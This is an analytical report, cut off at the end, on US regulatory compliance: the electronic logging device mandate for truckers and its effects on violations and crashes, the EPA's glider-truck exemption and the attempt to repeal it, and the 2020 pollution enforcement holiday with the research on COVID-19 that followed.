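In mid-September 2017, three months before the deadline, only 15 percent of carriers with 5 to 99 trucks had begun to adopt the devices, according to Spot's *Effects of the ELD Mandate* (2020), a company's summary of later research. Miller and colleagues used weekly surveys covering 3,910 small and medium-sized carriers to track whether each had complied or at least started to install devices during the last four months before the deadline.

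Larger carriers in this group adopted the devices earlier, though not in proportion to their size, and the gap narrowed as the deadline approached. Carriers that worked across a wide area were also ahead of regional ones, and their lead grew towards December. Miller and colleagues explain both patterns partly by how useful the device is to its owner. A manager with 60 drivers spread across the country learns a lot from it, while someone who owns and drives one truck learns nothing new. Small carriers also had less capital to spend, and regulators watched them less closely.

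Some carriers resisted because they feared the devices would put them out of business or wrongly believed that a device would alert the police to every violation. FMCSA had estimated the average cost at $495 per truck per year, a small part of the cost of running a truck. Drivers who regularly went over the limits stood to lose more from reduced driving time, and each month they waited postponed that loss. The surveys ended in December 2017, so they cannot show how many latecomers held out until April, although Spot reports that the approach of strict enforcement led more of them to adopt the devices.

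Large fleets also waited once they had a grace period. They had adopted the older recorders in greater numbers than small firms, so they gained most from the extra two years. FreightWaves' *Recent study finds ELD mandate had no significant impact on crash rates* reported that, in a January 2019 survey of carriers still using these recorders, just over half planned to wait until the last quarter of the year to replace them. These carriers had no particular reason to expect an extension, and most of them probably saw no benefit in moving sooner.

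### Hours violations under light and strict enforcement

The main evidence on what the rule achieved comes from Scott, Balthrop and Miller's *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (2021). They combined data on four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between 1 January 2017 and 1 September 2018. They sorted the carriers by size and used difference-in-differences to compare the months before the rule with the periods of light and strict enforcement. Eight of the largest carriers, which had installed devices years earlier, served as the less affected group.

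The figures below come from the first version of the study *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (2019), as FreightWaves reported them. Intentional violations include false logs, missing logs and driving past the daily limit. An owner-operator is a driver who runs a business with their own truck.

| | Before the rule | Light enforcement | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
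| Inspections with an intentional hours violation, all carriers | 6.0% | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| Same, owner-operators | 10.7% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Same, large carriers | 0.85% | 0.89% | 0.75% |
| Crashes per week | 1,717 | 1,912 | 1,703 |

*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' own article in MHL News, reports that the most serious violations were down roughly 36 percent soon after the rule began and more than 50 percent under strict enforcement. About 70 percent of the improvement, or 2.2 of the 3.1 percentage points, came during the soft start. For owner-operators the share was 57 percent, so the threat of losing the use of their truck seems to have mattered more to them. The published paper found that carriers with one truck had 43 percent fewer hours violations after the mandate, according to the University of Arkansas, where Balthrop works.

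The effect of the penalties themselves is harder to determine. Every carrier moved from light to strict enforcement on the same day, and some were still installing devices in the spring, so violations might have kept falling under light enforcement too. Spot also mentions that inspectors may have looked less hard for violations once they saw a working device.

A rough calculation suggests that strict enforcement from the first day would have saved about two more lives. FMCSA forecast that the rule would save 26 lives a year, or seven or eight over the 15 weeks of the soft start. If the protection grew in proportion to the fall in violations, about 70 percent of it was already in place during those weeks. This assumes the forecast was right, and the crash data give some reason to doubt it.

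### Why the crash counts are hard to read

Weekly crashes rose by 11 percent during light enforcement, then fell to 1,703 under strict enforcement, slightly below the 1,717 before the rule. These periods are hard to compare because they cover different seasons. The earlier average covers almost a whole year, while the light period ran from a week before Christmas to the end of March, when drivers face ice, snow and long nights, so the rise can't simply be blamed on the leniency or the devices. The strict period includes only spring and summer, which may make the devices look better than they were.

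The expected gain was also small compared with these swings. FMCSA forecast that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes a year, which is about 35 a week, or 2 percent of the total in the study. The count rose by almost 200 a week in the light-enforcement period, so a gain of the forecast size could have occurred without showing in the totals.

Comparing the same months in 2017 and 2018 removes most of the seasonal problem. Weekly crashes rose by 11.6 percent among owner-operators, while large carriers had a slight drop that was not statistically significant. For carriers with 2 to 20 trucks, the increase was 9 percent, according to the University of Arkansas's *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*. Because more small carriers or more freight could also have caused the increase, the researchers accounted for freight spending, company registrations and the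 number of inspections. They still found no improvement among small carriers relative to large ones.

The published conclusion is more cautious than the title of the press release. Scott and colleagues say that crashes at small firms did not fall relative to large firms and may have increased. This caution is justified because eight very large fleets are not much like a driver with one truck, and a busy year for freight could affect the two groups differently in ways that a spending index does not capture. The evidence is fairly good that the rule failed to make small carriers safer in its first months, but weaker that it made them more dangerous.

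### From tired drivers to hurried ones

Pressure to hurry may explain why drivers obeyed the limits on their hours but crashed as often as before. Most long-distance drivers earn by the mile, and the 14-hour window keeps running while they wait. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* describes how Lisa and Lee Schmitt, a couple, drove a load of eggs from Minnesota to Iowa. They came on duty at 9 a.m., but a mechanical fault and slow loading kept them there until 2 p.m. They had a six-hour trip ahead and had to stop driving by 11 p.m. With a paper log, they could have changed the numbers if traffic had held them up. Once the device recorded the hours, a driver in their position could only go faster or arrive late.

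Suppose a driver used to cover 600 miles in 12 hours, an hour over the limit, at an average of 50 miles an hour. To cover the same distance in the legal 11 hours, the driver must average almost 55, which is 9 percent faster, and the log will show no hours violation.

Criminologists call this *offense displacement*, in which people who are watched more closely for one offence commit more of another. In the published paper, citations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes, rose by 26 percent among carriers with one truck. An early article by the researchers gave a higher figure. It compared roughly the same months of 2017 and 2018 and found that owner-operators' unsafe-driving violations rose 43.4 percent, from 248 to 356 a week, compared with 18.6 percent for carriers with two to six trucks and 6.5 percent for large ones. The published estimate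 is the better guide to the size of the effect, but the early figures also show its timing. Owner-operators' violations were 22.7 percent higher under light enforcement and 35.3 percent higher under strict enforcement, which fits the idea that drivers sped up as the hours limits became harder to evade.

Citations depend on what officers notice as well as what drivers do. Officials need less time to review an electronic log than a paper one, and may have used the time saved to look for other violations. The comparison with large carriers does not fully rule this out, since their logs were electronic all along. CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* presented an industry analyst's finding that speeding violations had fallen in the months after April 2018. The analyst attributed the drop to the many logging systems that also report a truck's speed to the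 company's office, which leads drivers to slow down. Drivers may have slowed down in fleets where a manager reads the reports, while drivers who work for themselves sped up.

Replacing tired drivers with hurried ones could easily do more harm than good. According to the University of Arkansas, research has found only a fairly limited link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes, and a much stronger link with unsafe driving. One federal study, cited in the 2015 rule, found that fatigue played a part in crashes that killed an average of 85 people a year between 2005 and 2009. The hours limit is also an imprecise measure of fatigue. Scott told FreightWaves that nobody wants a driver at the wheel for 20 hours, but that drivers should be able to go 15 or 30 minutes over to reach a safer place to stop. Both would count as violations, so a falling violation rate partly reflects fewer drivers making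 sensible decisions to run slightly over the limit.

### What later data add

Federal reviews have not settled whether the logging mandate improved safety. In a 2023 report to Congress, the Transportation Department said that hours violations had fallen but that "confounding factors" made the effect on safety hard to isolate, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*. The government had suspended the hours rules for some loads during the pandemic, loosened them for everyone in September 2020, and set up a database of drivers' drug and alcohol violations. Cullen (2023) reported in *FMCSA* that the agency's study of the 2020 changes found no significant effect on crashes or deaths, and that the logging mandate was one of the factors complicating that study.

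Even the gain in compliance may have partly faded. On the agency's own measure, which gives much lower rates than the study's, the share of inspections with an hours violation fell from 1.19 percent in December 2017 to 0.52 percent in November 2018, according to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, but was back up to about 0.77 percent by December 2021. The share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45 percent in 2018 to 5.07 percent in 2023. The rate of fatal truck crashes per mile rose 5.4 percent from 2016 to 2020, but that comparison starts before the rule and ends in the pandemic, so it is weak evidence of the devices' effect.

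Earlier research had been more favourable. Miller and colleagues list studies that linked monitoring technology to fewer crashes and violations, but the carriers in those studies had chosen to install it. They may have been more careful to begin with, and their managers wanted the information, whereas a mandate also covers carriers that did not want it.

### Fake logs and the 2026 crackdown

The fall in violations is only as reliable as the logs. Manufacturers had certified their own devices since February 2016, and FMCSA eventually concluded that this let faulty models onto its list and let some removed models return, according to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process*. FreightWaves' *FMCSA overhauls vetting of truckers’ ELDs* reported that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had warned the agency about fake logs after a truck crash.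 In December 2025 FMCSA began checking new applications against its records of revoked and pending devices. It had revoked 38 devices that year, over 80 percent more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors*.

On 12 November 2026 the agency removed 133 devices at once, the most ever. Lockridge (2026), in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*, described allegations that some providers let carriers call a support line to erase driving time and invent rest periods while the truck was moving, and that others produced logs in which trucks travelled at up to 130 miles an hour. Erasing driving time makes a truck appear to go faster because the log must still account for the full distance. The American Trucking Associations, an industry group, wants independent certification to replace self-certification by manufacturers.

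These discoveries suggest that some drivers who appeared to comply had only found a better way to cheat, though they do not show how much of the fall in violations in 2018 was false. Carriers now have a 60-day grace period to replace a revoked device, after which inspectors may order their trucks off the road, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026). After an earlier removal, in December 2025, FMCSA told drivers to use paper logs or logging software in the meantime, as CDLLife's *FMCSA knocks four ELDs off list of approved devices* reported. The grace period is fair to carriers that bought a device in good faith, but it also applies to those that paid for the support line.

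Scott and colleagues thought that more flexible hours might reduce the pressure to speed, especially for small carriers, which have to wait for loading while large carriers can leave spare trailers at a customer's warehouse and collect them loaded. FMCSA is now preparing two trials for 2027 that would let drivers pause the 14-hour clock or split their rest into longer pieces, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026). Land Line reported in 2019 that the owner-operators' association was worried safety advocates would use Scott and colleagues' study to argue for speed limiters. The government has since withdrawn its proposal for limiters on heavy vehicles, arguing that trucks moving slower than surrounding traffic are a hazard.

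FMCSA's fact sheet *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026) affirms the exemption for trucks from before model year 2000. The University of Arkansas article suggested studying whether firms were using old trucks to avoid the mandate, even though those trucks are less reliable and burn more fuel. The exemption has no end date, so drivers who dislike the devices still have a reason to keep using old engines.

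## Glider trucks and the exemption for small builders

A *glider kit* is a new truck frame with a cab, front axle and brakes. A builder adds an engine, transmission and rear axle, usually from an older truck, to make a glider truck. Builders marketed these trucks as new, but for years the EPA held their engines only to the pollution limits of the engines' original model year. This concession suited a repair trade, but it also let a few companies sell thousands of new trucks a year with 1990s levels of exhaust pollution.

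### From salvage to mass production

Gliders began as a way to salvage parts. If a crash wrecks a truck but not its engine, the owner can use a kit to put the engine in a new body, and the engine pollutes no more than before.

Tighter engine limits gave buyers another reason to want a glider truck. Engines from 1998 to 2003 could emit 4 grams of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog and fine particles, for each horsepower-hour of work. Under standards that the EPA adopted in January 2001, new engines may emit 0.2 grams, and a tenth as much soot as before. Manufacturers had six years' notice, and the nitrogen oxide limit then covered half of their sales from 2007 and all of them from 2010. *Combatting Pollution in Diesel Trucks* says the programme would prevent an estimated 8,300 early deaths a year. But the limits did not apply to a rebuilt engine from 1999, because it did not count as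 new.

Glider sales rose from a few hundred a year in 2004 to 2006 to several thousand a year a decade later, according to *Glider Kit, Engine, and Vehicle Regulations* (Lattanzio and Lowry, 2018), a report for Congress. The EPA settled on an estimate of 10,000 a year from 2015, based on what people in the industry told the agency, because builders did not have to report their production.

The EPA concluded that builders were trying to get around the 2007 limits, while the builders said that customers wanted a cheaper and more reliable truck. Both can be true, because the equipment that cleans a modern truck's exhaust costs money and uses energy, so a buyer who wants a cheap truck has a reason to prefer an engine without it.

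Used parts could also exempt a glider truck from other safety rules. If the engine dated from before 2000, the driver did not need an electronic log. If the engine, transmission and drive axles were all used, and at least two of them came from the same vehicle, the truck did not count as newly manufactured under federal safety standards, so it did not need electronic stability control. Regulators expected that technology to prevent 40 to 56 percent of one common type of rollover crash.

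### What the old engines emitted

The EPA estimated that without new restrictions gliders would make up about 5 percent of the heavy tractors on the road in 2025 and produce about a third of the nitrogen oxides and soot from all heavy tractors. The estimate assumed that builders would keep selling 10,000 gliders a year and that the engines would pollute as much as the 1998 to 2001 standards allowed, since most gliders reportedly used engines from those years.

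The two shares together imply that a glider pollutes about 9.5 times as much as the average of the other trucks. This is well below the EPA's direct comparison, which found that an engine from before 2002 emits 20 to 40 times as much as a current one. The gap makes sense if many of the other trucks in 2025 were still fairly old. The builders put the gliders' share of pollution at under 12 percent. If they accepted that gliders would be 5 percent of the fleet, a glider could still pollute up to about two and a half times as much as other trucks under their estimate.

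The agency also estimated that soot from a single model year of unrestricted gliders would cause up to 1,600 early deaths, and that removing all their emissions would bring health benefits worth $6 billion to $14 billion a year. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Proposed Repeal of Requirements for Glider Vehicles* cites a range of $3 billion to $11 billion, from a different part of the 2016 record. These estimates come from models and depend heavily on the sales estimate.

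The emissions of individual trucks are known with more certainty because the EPA measured some. In October and November 2017 its laboratory in Michigan tested two Peterbilt gliders, from model years 2016 and 2017, on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that simulates driving. Fitzgerald, a large glider builder in Tennessee, had rebuilt both engines, which the laboratory believed dated from 1998 to 2002. Environmental Defense Fund's *Appendix to Emergency Motion of July 17, 2018* (2018) reproduces the results. At highway speed the gliders emitted about 43 times as much nitrogen oxide and 55 times as much soot as ordinary tractors from 2014 and 2015. In stop-and-go driving they emitted 4 to 5 times as much nitrogen oxide and 50 to 450 times as much soot.

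The laboratory tested only two trucks, both from one rebuilder, and one arrived with its check-engine light on. It tested that truck as it was, then fixed a faulty sensor connection and tested it again. Fitzgerald and others suspected that Volvo, which makes competing trucks and engines, had influenced the work. The EPA's inspector general, an internal watchdog, investigated after requests from Congress and concluded in July 2019 that the testing had followed standard practice, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported.

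### The cap of 2016

In October 2016, as part of a larger rule on greenhouse gases from trucks, the EPA classified gliders as new motor vehicles, so their engines would have to meet the standards for the year of assembly. To allow for real salvage, the agency let an engine keep its original standards if it was less than three years old, had run for less than 100,000 miles, or was still within its official useful life.

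For older engines the agency set a limit on numbers, in stages.

| Period | Gliders with older engines that a builder could make |
|---|---|
| Before 2017 | No limit |
| 2017 | As many as in the builder's best year from 2010 to 2014 |
| From 2018 | Small builders only: the same number or 300, whichever was lower |
| From 2021 | Same limit, but the truck also had to meet greenhouse gas standards |

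The 2017 allowance gave the largest builders a year to adjust without letting them expand. It also reduced the risk of a rush to buy. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the agencies hoped to avoid a "pre-buy" between the announcement and January, when the first limit began.

This kind of cap worked because, as the EPA found, a small number of assemblers made most gliders, while several hundred others each made ten or fewer a year. A workshop whose best year was 8 trucks could keep making 8, but a company whose best year was 3,000 had to cut its output of old-engined gliders by 90 percent or switch to cleaner engines. Nobody had to inspect workshops to decide whether they were really doing repairs, because very few repairers need 300 kits a year.

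A limit on the number of trucks also roughly limits pollution, because gliders with similar engines pollute by similar amounts. A limit on employees would not have done this, since a company with few staff can assemble many kits.

The cap also avoids giving builders a reason to stay small, unlike the rules that lead French firms to stop at 49 employees. A builder that makes a 301st glider must put a compliant engine in it, but the first 300 remain exempt, so the company can grow with cleaner engines without losing its exemption. Splitting the business would not help much, because only small manufacturers that sold at least one glider in 2014 qualify, which excludes new companies. The size test also counts the staff and revenue of affiliated firms together. Builders must notify the EPA in advance, label each exempt truck, and give the kit's supplier a signed statement that they will stay within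 the limit.

Even so, 300 is a fairly generous number. If 10,000 gliders cause up to 1,600 early deaths, the top of the EPA's range, then a builder that used its whole allowance would add up to 48 with each year's trucks. The cap kept this harm from growing, and the EPA accepted the remaining harm to spare small firms.

### The builders' case

The builders' strongest argument was price. A glider cost about 25 percent less than a comparable new truck, which made it popular with small businesses and drivers who owned their trucks. EPA's *Repeal of Emission Requirements for Glider Vehicles, Glider Engines, and Glider Kits* (2017) also reported the industry's claims that a glider needed less maintenance than the worn-out truck it replaced and spent less time off the road. One commenter wrote that rebuilding an engine and transmission takes 85 percent less energy than making new ones.

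Gliders may also have had a small advantage on greenhouse gases. In the EPA's tests they emitted less carbon dioxide than the ordinary tractors, though the comparison did not account for differences in aerodynamic drag. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated an advantage of 4 to 9 percent depending on the assumptions, and argued that improvements in new engines were quickly removing it. Such an advantage would not offset the gliders' emissions of soot and nitrogen oxides, which harm people who live near the road.

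The rest of the case concerned jobs in rural places where a glider builder could be an important employer. Three companies, including Fitzgerald, told the EPA in July 2017 that the limits due in January would effectively eliminate their industry. The agency accepted that jobs were at risk, but neither its repeal proposal nor its later promise of leniency gave a number, which makes it hard to weigh the jobs against the deaths. The rule also weakens the companies' claim, because builders could still sell any number of gliders with modern engines. The companies were in effect admitting that customers wanted the old engines.

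Volvo, Daimler and Navistar wanted the limits to stay, although Daimler sold glider kits. The truck and engine makers had spent heavily on cleaner engines and did not want to compete with trucks that lacked them. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Freightliner, a Daimler brand, would phase down its kits whatever the government decided. Companies that had prepared for the EU's deforestation law later made a similar complaint.

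### A repeal without an analysis

Scott Pruitt, who ran the EPA from early 2017, met the chief executive of a large glider builder that May. The industry submitted its petition in July, and in November Pruitt proposed to repeal the glider limits. His argument rested on the Clean Air Act, which lets the EPA set standards for "new motor vehicles" and defines them as vehicles that no final buyer has yet owned. A glider seems to fit that definition, and the EPA had noted in its 2016 rule that builders advertised gliders as new. Pruitt responded in the proposal that Congress meant "a true 'showroom new' vehicle", made entirely of new parts.

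The EPA acknowledged in its proposal that a separate clause of the Act lets it set emission standards for rebuilt truck engines. The agency could therefore have dropped its claim that gliders were new vehicles and still limited their pollution, but it chose not to propose this.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Failed to Develop Required Cost and Benefit Analyses* (2019) describes how the proposal came about. A presidential order requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of any rule with an annual effect of $100 million or more, and the EPA had put the benefits of the glider limits at $6 billion or more. Managers told the inspector general that Pruitt had ordered them to skip the analysis. In October 2017 an EPA lawyer wrote to colleagues that any analysis would probably not be as "supportive" of the proposal as some might like. The day before Pruitt signed the proposal,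 the agency moved it to a category with lighter requirements. The White House budget office refused to give the inspector general documents about its part in the change.

The proposal repeated the petitioners' account of a Tennessee Tech University study, which had found that rebuilt engines from 2002 to 2007 performed about as well as those from the original manufacturers. Fitzgerald had paid for the study. Lattanzio and Lowry note that the only public account of its results was a letter from the university's president to a member of Congress. The study also concerned later engines than most gliders reportedly used, so even a sound result would not have refuted the EPA's figures for pre-2002 engines.

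On 19 February 2018 the university's president wrote to Pruitt that experts within the university had questioned the study's methods and accuracy. He asked the EPA not to use the study while the university looked into an allegation of research misconduct. Heavy Duty Trucking later reported that the university had withdrawn it. The EPA had published its own laboratory results on 20 November 2017, four days after its repeal proposal came out.

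In spring 2018, the White House budget office reportedly sent back the final repeal because it still had no analysis of the pollution the repeal would cause.

### Twenty days of leniency

The cap of 300 had applied since January 2018, and some builders had already reached it. On 6 July, Pruitt's last day in office, the head of enforcement promised not to enforce it. Bodine (2018) told builders in *Conditional No Action Assurance Regarding Small Manufacturers of Glider Vehicles* that in 2018 and 2019 they could each make as many old-engined gliders as they had been allowed in 2017. The promise also covered companies that supplied them with kits. It would lapse after a year, or sooner if the EPA formally extended the deadline.

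Bodine's reasoning shows how a mere proposal can change what firms do. She explained that builders had used up their 2018 allowance "in reliance on" the repeal proposed in November, and would now have to stop production and lose jobs. In the model of waiting, these builders had put a high value on *q*, the chance that the rule would not hold. They had no legal basis for doing so, since the limits stayed in force throughout. The promise then protected them from the consequences of relying on the repeal, but did little for a builder that had spread its 300 trucks over the year or bought modern engines.

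Three environmental groups asked a federal appeals court for an emergency order on 17 July. They submitted an analysis, commissioned by the Environmental Defense Fund, estimating that two years without enforcement would cause more than 1,700 early deaths over the life of the extra trucks. Thirteen states had already urged the EPA to back down. On 18 July the court voted two to one to block the EPA's promise not to enforce the rule while it considered the request.

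The court never ruled on whether the promise was lawful, because Andrew Wheeler, the new acting head of the EPA, withdrew it on 26 July, after 20 days. He wrote that the agency suspends enforcement only in extremely unusual circumstances, and that applying the current rules to the glider industry did not qualify. Wheeler said he still wanted to revise the rule, but the agency shelved the repeal, and the limits have applied since 2018, according to Overdrive's *EPA erred in pursuit to repeal glider kit regs, watchdog finds*.

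A lasting repeal could have brought far more gliders than the 10,000 a year in the EPA's estimate. At a public hearing, truck dealers and repair shops said sales might reach 25 to 30 percent of all new trucks, or up to 60,000 a year, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Emission and Health Effects of Glider Vehicles*. Some of these witnesses probably feared the competition, so their figure is best treated as an upper limit. Still, buyers who expect rivals to save 25 percent with gliders have a strong reason to buy them too.

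### Whether the cap survived in 2026

In February 2026 the EPA abolished all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The text of its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding and Motor Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Emission Standards* (2026) shows that the glider limits remained in place, even though they came from a greenhouse gas rule.

Until the repeal, the glider provisions required the whole truck to meet greenhouse gas standards and its engine to meet limits on soot and nitrogen oxides. The repeal removed only the first requirement. The amended rule still forbids the sale of a new vehicle, "including a vehicle assembled from a glider kit", unless its engine has the required certification. The agency also reprinted the exemption for small builders in full, including the limit of 300 a year, the condition about sales in 2014 and the signed statement to suppliers. The changes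 took effect on 20 April 2026.

The cap is less secure than this suggests. The EPA had proposed to delete the whole section that contains it. It kept much of the section because the Transportation Department's fuel economy programme refers to it, and said it would consider removing the remaining provisions for that programme once the department has updated its own rules. If the EPA removed only the exemption, small builders would lose their allowance of 300 trucks, but if it also removed the engine requirement, the market would be open again.

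### Coal plants that kept the old rules

Grandfathering normally matters less over time, because no new equipment qualifies and the old equipment wears out. Glider kits removed that limit by letting builders reuse exempt engines in new trucks. Coal-fired power plants show that an exemption can last a long time even without this kind of reuse.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 set national emission limits for new plants and mostly left existing ones to the states, whose rules were often looser. Amendments in 1977 required old plants to install modern controls when they underwent a major modification, but routine maintenance did not count. Owners therefore had a reason to keep repairing old plants, because a replacement would need expensive equipment from the start. The EU AI Act similarly exempts some AI systems already in use until their design changes significantly.

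The economist Robert Stavins reviewed rules of this type in 2006 and argued that they slow the replacement of old equipment and, in some conditions, can leave pollution higher than having no rule. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. In 1993 Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue published a study of 44 American electric utilities from 1969 to 1983. They found that stricter rules for new plants led utilities to keep their old equipment longer, but they did not detect a significant effect of this ageing on emissions.

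In the late 1990s the government began enforcing the rule on modifications more strictly and narrowed what counted as routine maintenance, so exempt plants risked losing their exemption if they invested too much. In a 2012 paper, James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram found some evidence that these plants cut their capital spending in response, but no clear change in their fuel efficiency or emissions.

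## The US pollution enforcement holiday of 2020

In March 2020 Susan Bodine, the EPA official who had promised leniency to glider builders two years earlier, promised it to almost every firm the agency regulates. The EPA kept all its pollution limits but said it would not normally fine firms that failed to check whether they were meeting them. Two researchers at American University concluded that the policy increased pollution, COVID-19 cases and deaths. Their evidence is better for pollution than for the disease, and the missing checks make both conclusions harder to test.

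### What the EPA stopped enforcing

In mid-March the head of the American Petroleum Institute, an oil and gas lobby group, asked President Trump to exempt the industry from routine reporting and monitoring. The EPA announced its policy six days later, according to Grist.

*COVID-19 Implications for EPA's Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program* (Bodine, 2020) set out the terms on 26 March and backdated them to 13 March. The policy covered routine monitoring, sampling, laboratory analysis, tests of tanks and other equipment, staff training, and reports to the agency. The EPA did not expect to seek penalties for lapses in these duties if it agreed that the pandemic had caused them and the firm could supply documents on request. Firms still had to make every effort to comply, record what they had missed and why, and return to compliance as soon as possible.

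If a firm could not reasonably report a lapse, it could keep the record in its own files and show it to the EPA only if asked. The agency generally did not plan to make firms catch up on missed monitoring that was due more often than every three months, but it still expected them to do missed annual tests and reports, even if late.

Bodine dealt separately with pollution above the legal limits. A firm whose pollution controls failed had to tell the authorities quickly, and the EPA would consider the pandemic when deciding whether to act against it. The policy did not cover crimes, imports or accidental releases, and water suppliers had to keep testing drinking water.

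These conditions resemble the good-faith test that the Justice Department later used for its data rule, but Bodine gave no end date. Two groups, one led by New York State, sued. On 29 June the EPA announced that the policy would end on 31 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020). It covered 172 days in all.

### Industrial counties before and after the memo

Claudia Persico and Kathryn Johnson studied the nearly 1,800 counties with at least one site on the Toxics Release Inventory, the EPA's list of industrial and federal sites that must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They compared counties with six or more sites, about a third of the total, with those that had one to five. If leniency led plants to pollute more, air quality should have worsened most in the counties with the most plants. The study used difference-in-differences around 26 March,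 with readings from EPA monitors and daily counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths.

Persico and Johnson (2021), in *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, reported that pollution rose by 11.8 percent, cases by 53 percent and deaths by 10.6 percent in more industrial counties relative to other counties. The estimates changed considerably before publication.

| Version | Fine particles | COVID-19 cases | COVID-19 deaths |
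|---|---|---|---|
| Slides, July 2020 | +13% | +38.8% | +19.1% |
| Revised draft, autumn 2020 | +14% | +53% | +10% |
| Published paper, May 2021 | +11.8% | +53% | +10.6% |

The first draft of *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic* (Persico and Johnson, 2020) estimated that fine particle pollution rose by 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre of air, or about 12 percent. That estimate stayed fairly stable across drafts, but between July and the autumn the estimated effect on deaths nearly halved and the estimated effect on cases grew by more than a third.

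### Other explanations for the rise in pollution

Persico and Johnson checked the same weeks of 2017, 2018 and 2019 and found no major difference between the two groups of counties. An ordinary seasonal pattern is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in 2020, but that year was unusual in other ways. Weather raised pollution in some regions that spring and lowered it in others, and the first draft of the paper left weather out of its pollution equation.

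The lockdowns are a more serious problem because they began in the same weeks. Between March and May, 42 states and territories ordered people to stay at home, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Total National Reported Clean Air Act Compliance-Monitoring Activities Decreased Slightly* (2021). Persico and Johnson accounted for these orders and for how far people travelled, measured with mobile phone data. But if traffic fell everywhere while factories kept running, the air would improve less in industrial counties, and the comparison would show a relative rise in pollution even if no plant had emitted more.

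A journal rejected the first version because its reviewers thought sick workers, rather than firms taking advantage of the memo, might have caused the extra pollution. Persico then removed the counties that had reported COVID-19 cases before the memo, and pollution still rose by a similar amount. This answers the objection about sick workers fairly well, but contractors being unable to travel or laboratories closing might still explain the rise. She also found that counties where pollution rose had more plants that the EPA had already marked as "high priority violators", which fits her explanation better than the innocent ones.

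Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied the same memo's effect in California in *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*. In the county they chose for its oil refineries, fine-particle levels stayed at their 2009 to 2019 average despite the lockdown. They suggest that refineries may have taken advantage of the policy, but refineries that kept operating within their permits could have produced the same result. The study adds little evidence because it covers only two pairs of counties.

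### Whether the effect on COVID-19 is plausible

Industrial counties tend to be denser. Carozzi, Provenzano and Roth found in *Urban density and COVID-19* that denser American counties had more deaths at first, but that the relationship had disappeared by December 2020. Density alone probably does not explain Persico and Johnson's results, which held up when they limited the less industrial group to counties with more than 700 people per square mile, when they excluded New York County, and when they excluded industrial counties with more than 1,000 people per square mile.

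These checks do less to rule out a difference in how fast the epidemic was growing. The first draft's county data on cases and deaths began on 22 March, only four days before the memo, so there was almost no earlier trend to compare. Small differences in growth also compound quickly. If daily cases grow by 20 percent a day in one group and 22 percent in the other, the second group has 54 percent more daily cases after 26 days, with no change in pollution. Growth slowed during April, so the real numbers would differ, but a 53 percent effect does not require a large difference in growth rates. The study accounted for the number of days since a county's first death, which only partly solves the problem because counties at the same stage can still have different growth rates.

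Other research suggests a much smaller effect. Austin, Carattini and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of contemporaneous air pollution on COVID-19 morbidity and mortality*, studied the same link using daily changes in wind direction, which alter a county's air independently of its factories' conduct or its lockdown. Their working paper, Austin et al. (2020), estimated that one extra microgram of fine particles raised confirmed cases by about 2 percent. At that rate, a rise of 0.8 micrograms would add about 1.6 percent, and Persico and Johnson's figure is more than 30 times as large.

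The two studies measure slightly different things. The wind study measures the effect of a brief change in pollution, and a lasting change could raise cases more because each extra infection leads to others. But even if the 1.6 percent increase compounded over six rounds of infection, cases would be only 10 percent higher.

The estimate for deaths is less extreme. Reilly (2020), in *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy*, reported that a Harvard study linked each extra microgram of long-term exposure to an 8 percent higher death rate. This would imply an increase of about 6 percent here, compared with Persico and Johnson's 10.6 percent, but the Harvard figure reflects years of breathing dirtier air, and the memo had been in force for only weeks.

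Cases rose five times as much as deaths, which is also odd. Persico and Johnson suggested that pollution made infections more severe, so more of them entered the official count. More severe infections should also have killed more people, though some of those deaths would have come later. Wider testing in populous counties could raise the number of confirmed cases without any change in the disease.

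Advocates nevertheless used the result with few reservations. Vermont Law School's *Federal Dereliction of Duty* (2021) cited the study for an estimated 7,046 additional deaths. That number depends on every step of the reasoning, from the memo to plants' emissions to the course of the epidemic, and is best treated as unproven.

### The EPA's reply

Andrew Wheeler, who ran the EPA, denied that the policy could have increased pollution. In May 2020 he told a Senate committee that under the policy "no one, anywhere in this country, is allowed to increase their emissions," according to Bloomberg Government's *Relaxed EPA Enforcement Threatens Mission, Agency Watchdog Says*. Kowalski's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases* reports that when a reporter asked about Persico and Johnson's study that summer, Wheeler said he had not seen it and described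 the changes as procedural. A spokeswoman later told Grist that the research gave "no support" to the claim that the policy had raised pollution.

Wheeler was right that the limits still legally applied, but Persico's argument was about firms' incentives. The EPA relies largely on firms' own reports to find violations, so a firm that stops reporting is less likely to be caught if it pollutes more than allowed. Persico also pointed out that a plant that tests less often may take longer to notice and repair a fault, even if nobody intends to break the rules.

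The agency also argued in its defence that enforcement had continued. It opened 78 criminal cases and started 215 civil actions between 16 March and 5 June, according to *Watchdog questions pandemic enforcement policy* (Bogardus, 2020). The EPA was still bringing cases, but these figures don't measure how many violations it would have found with normal monitoring.

### Few claims and many missing reports

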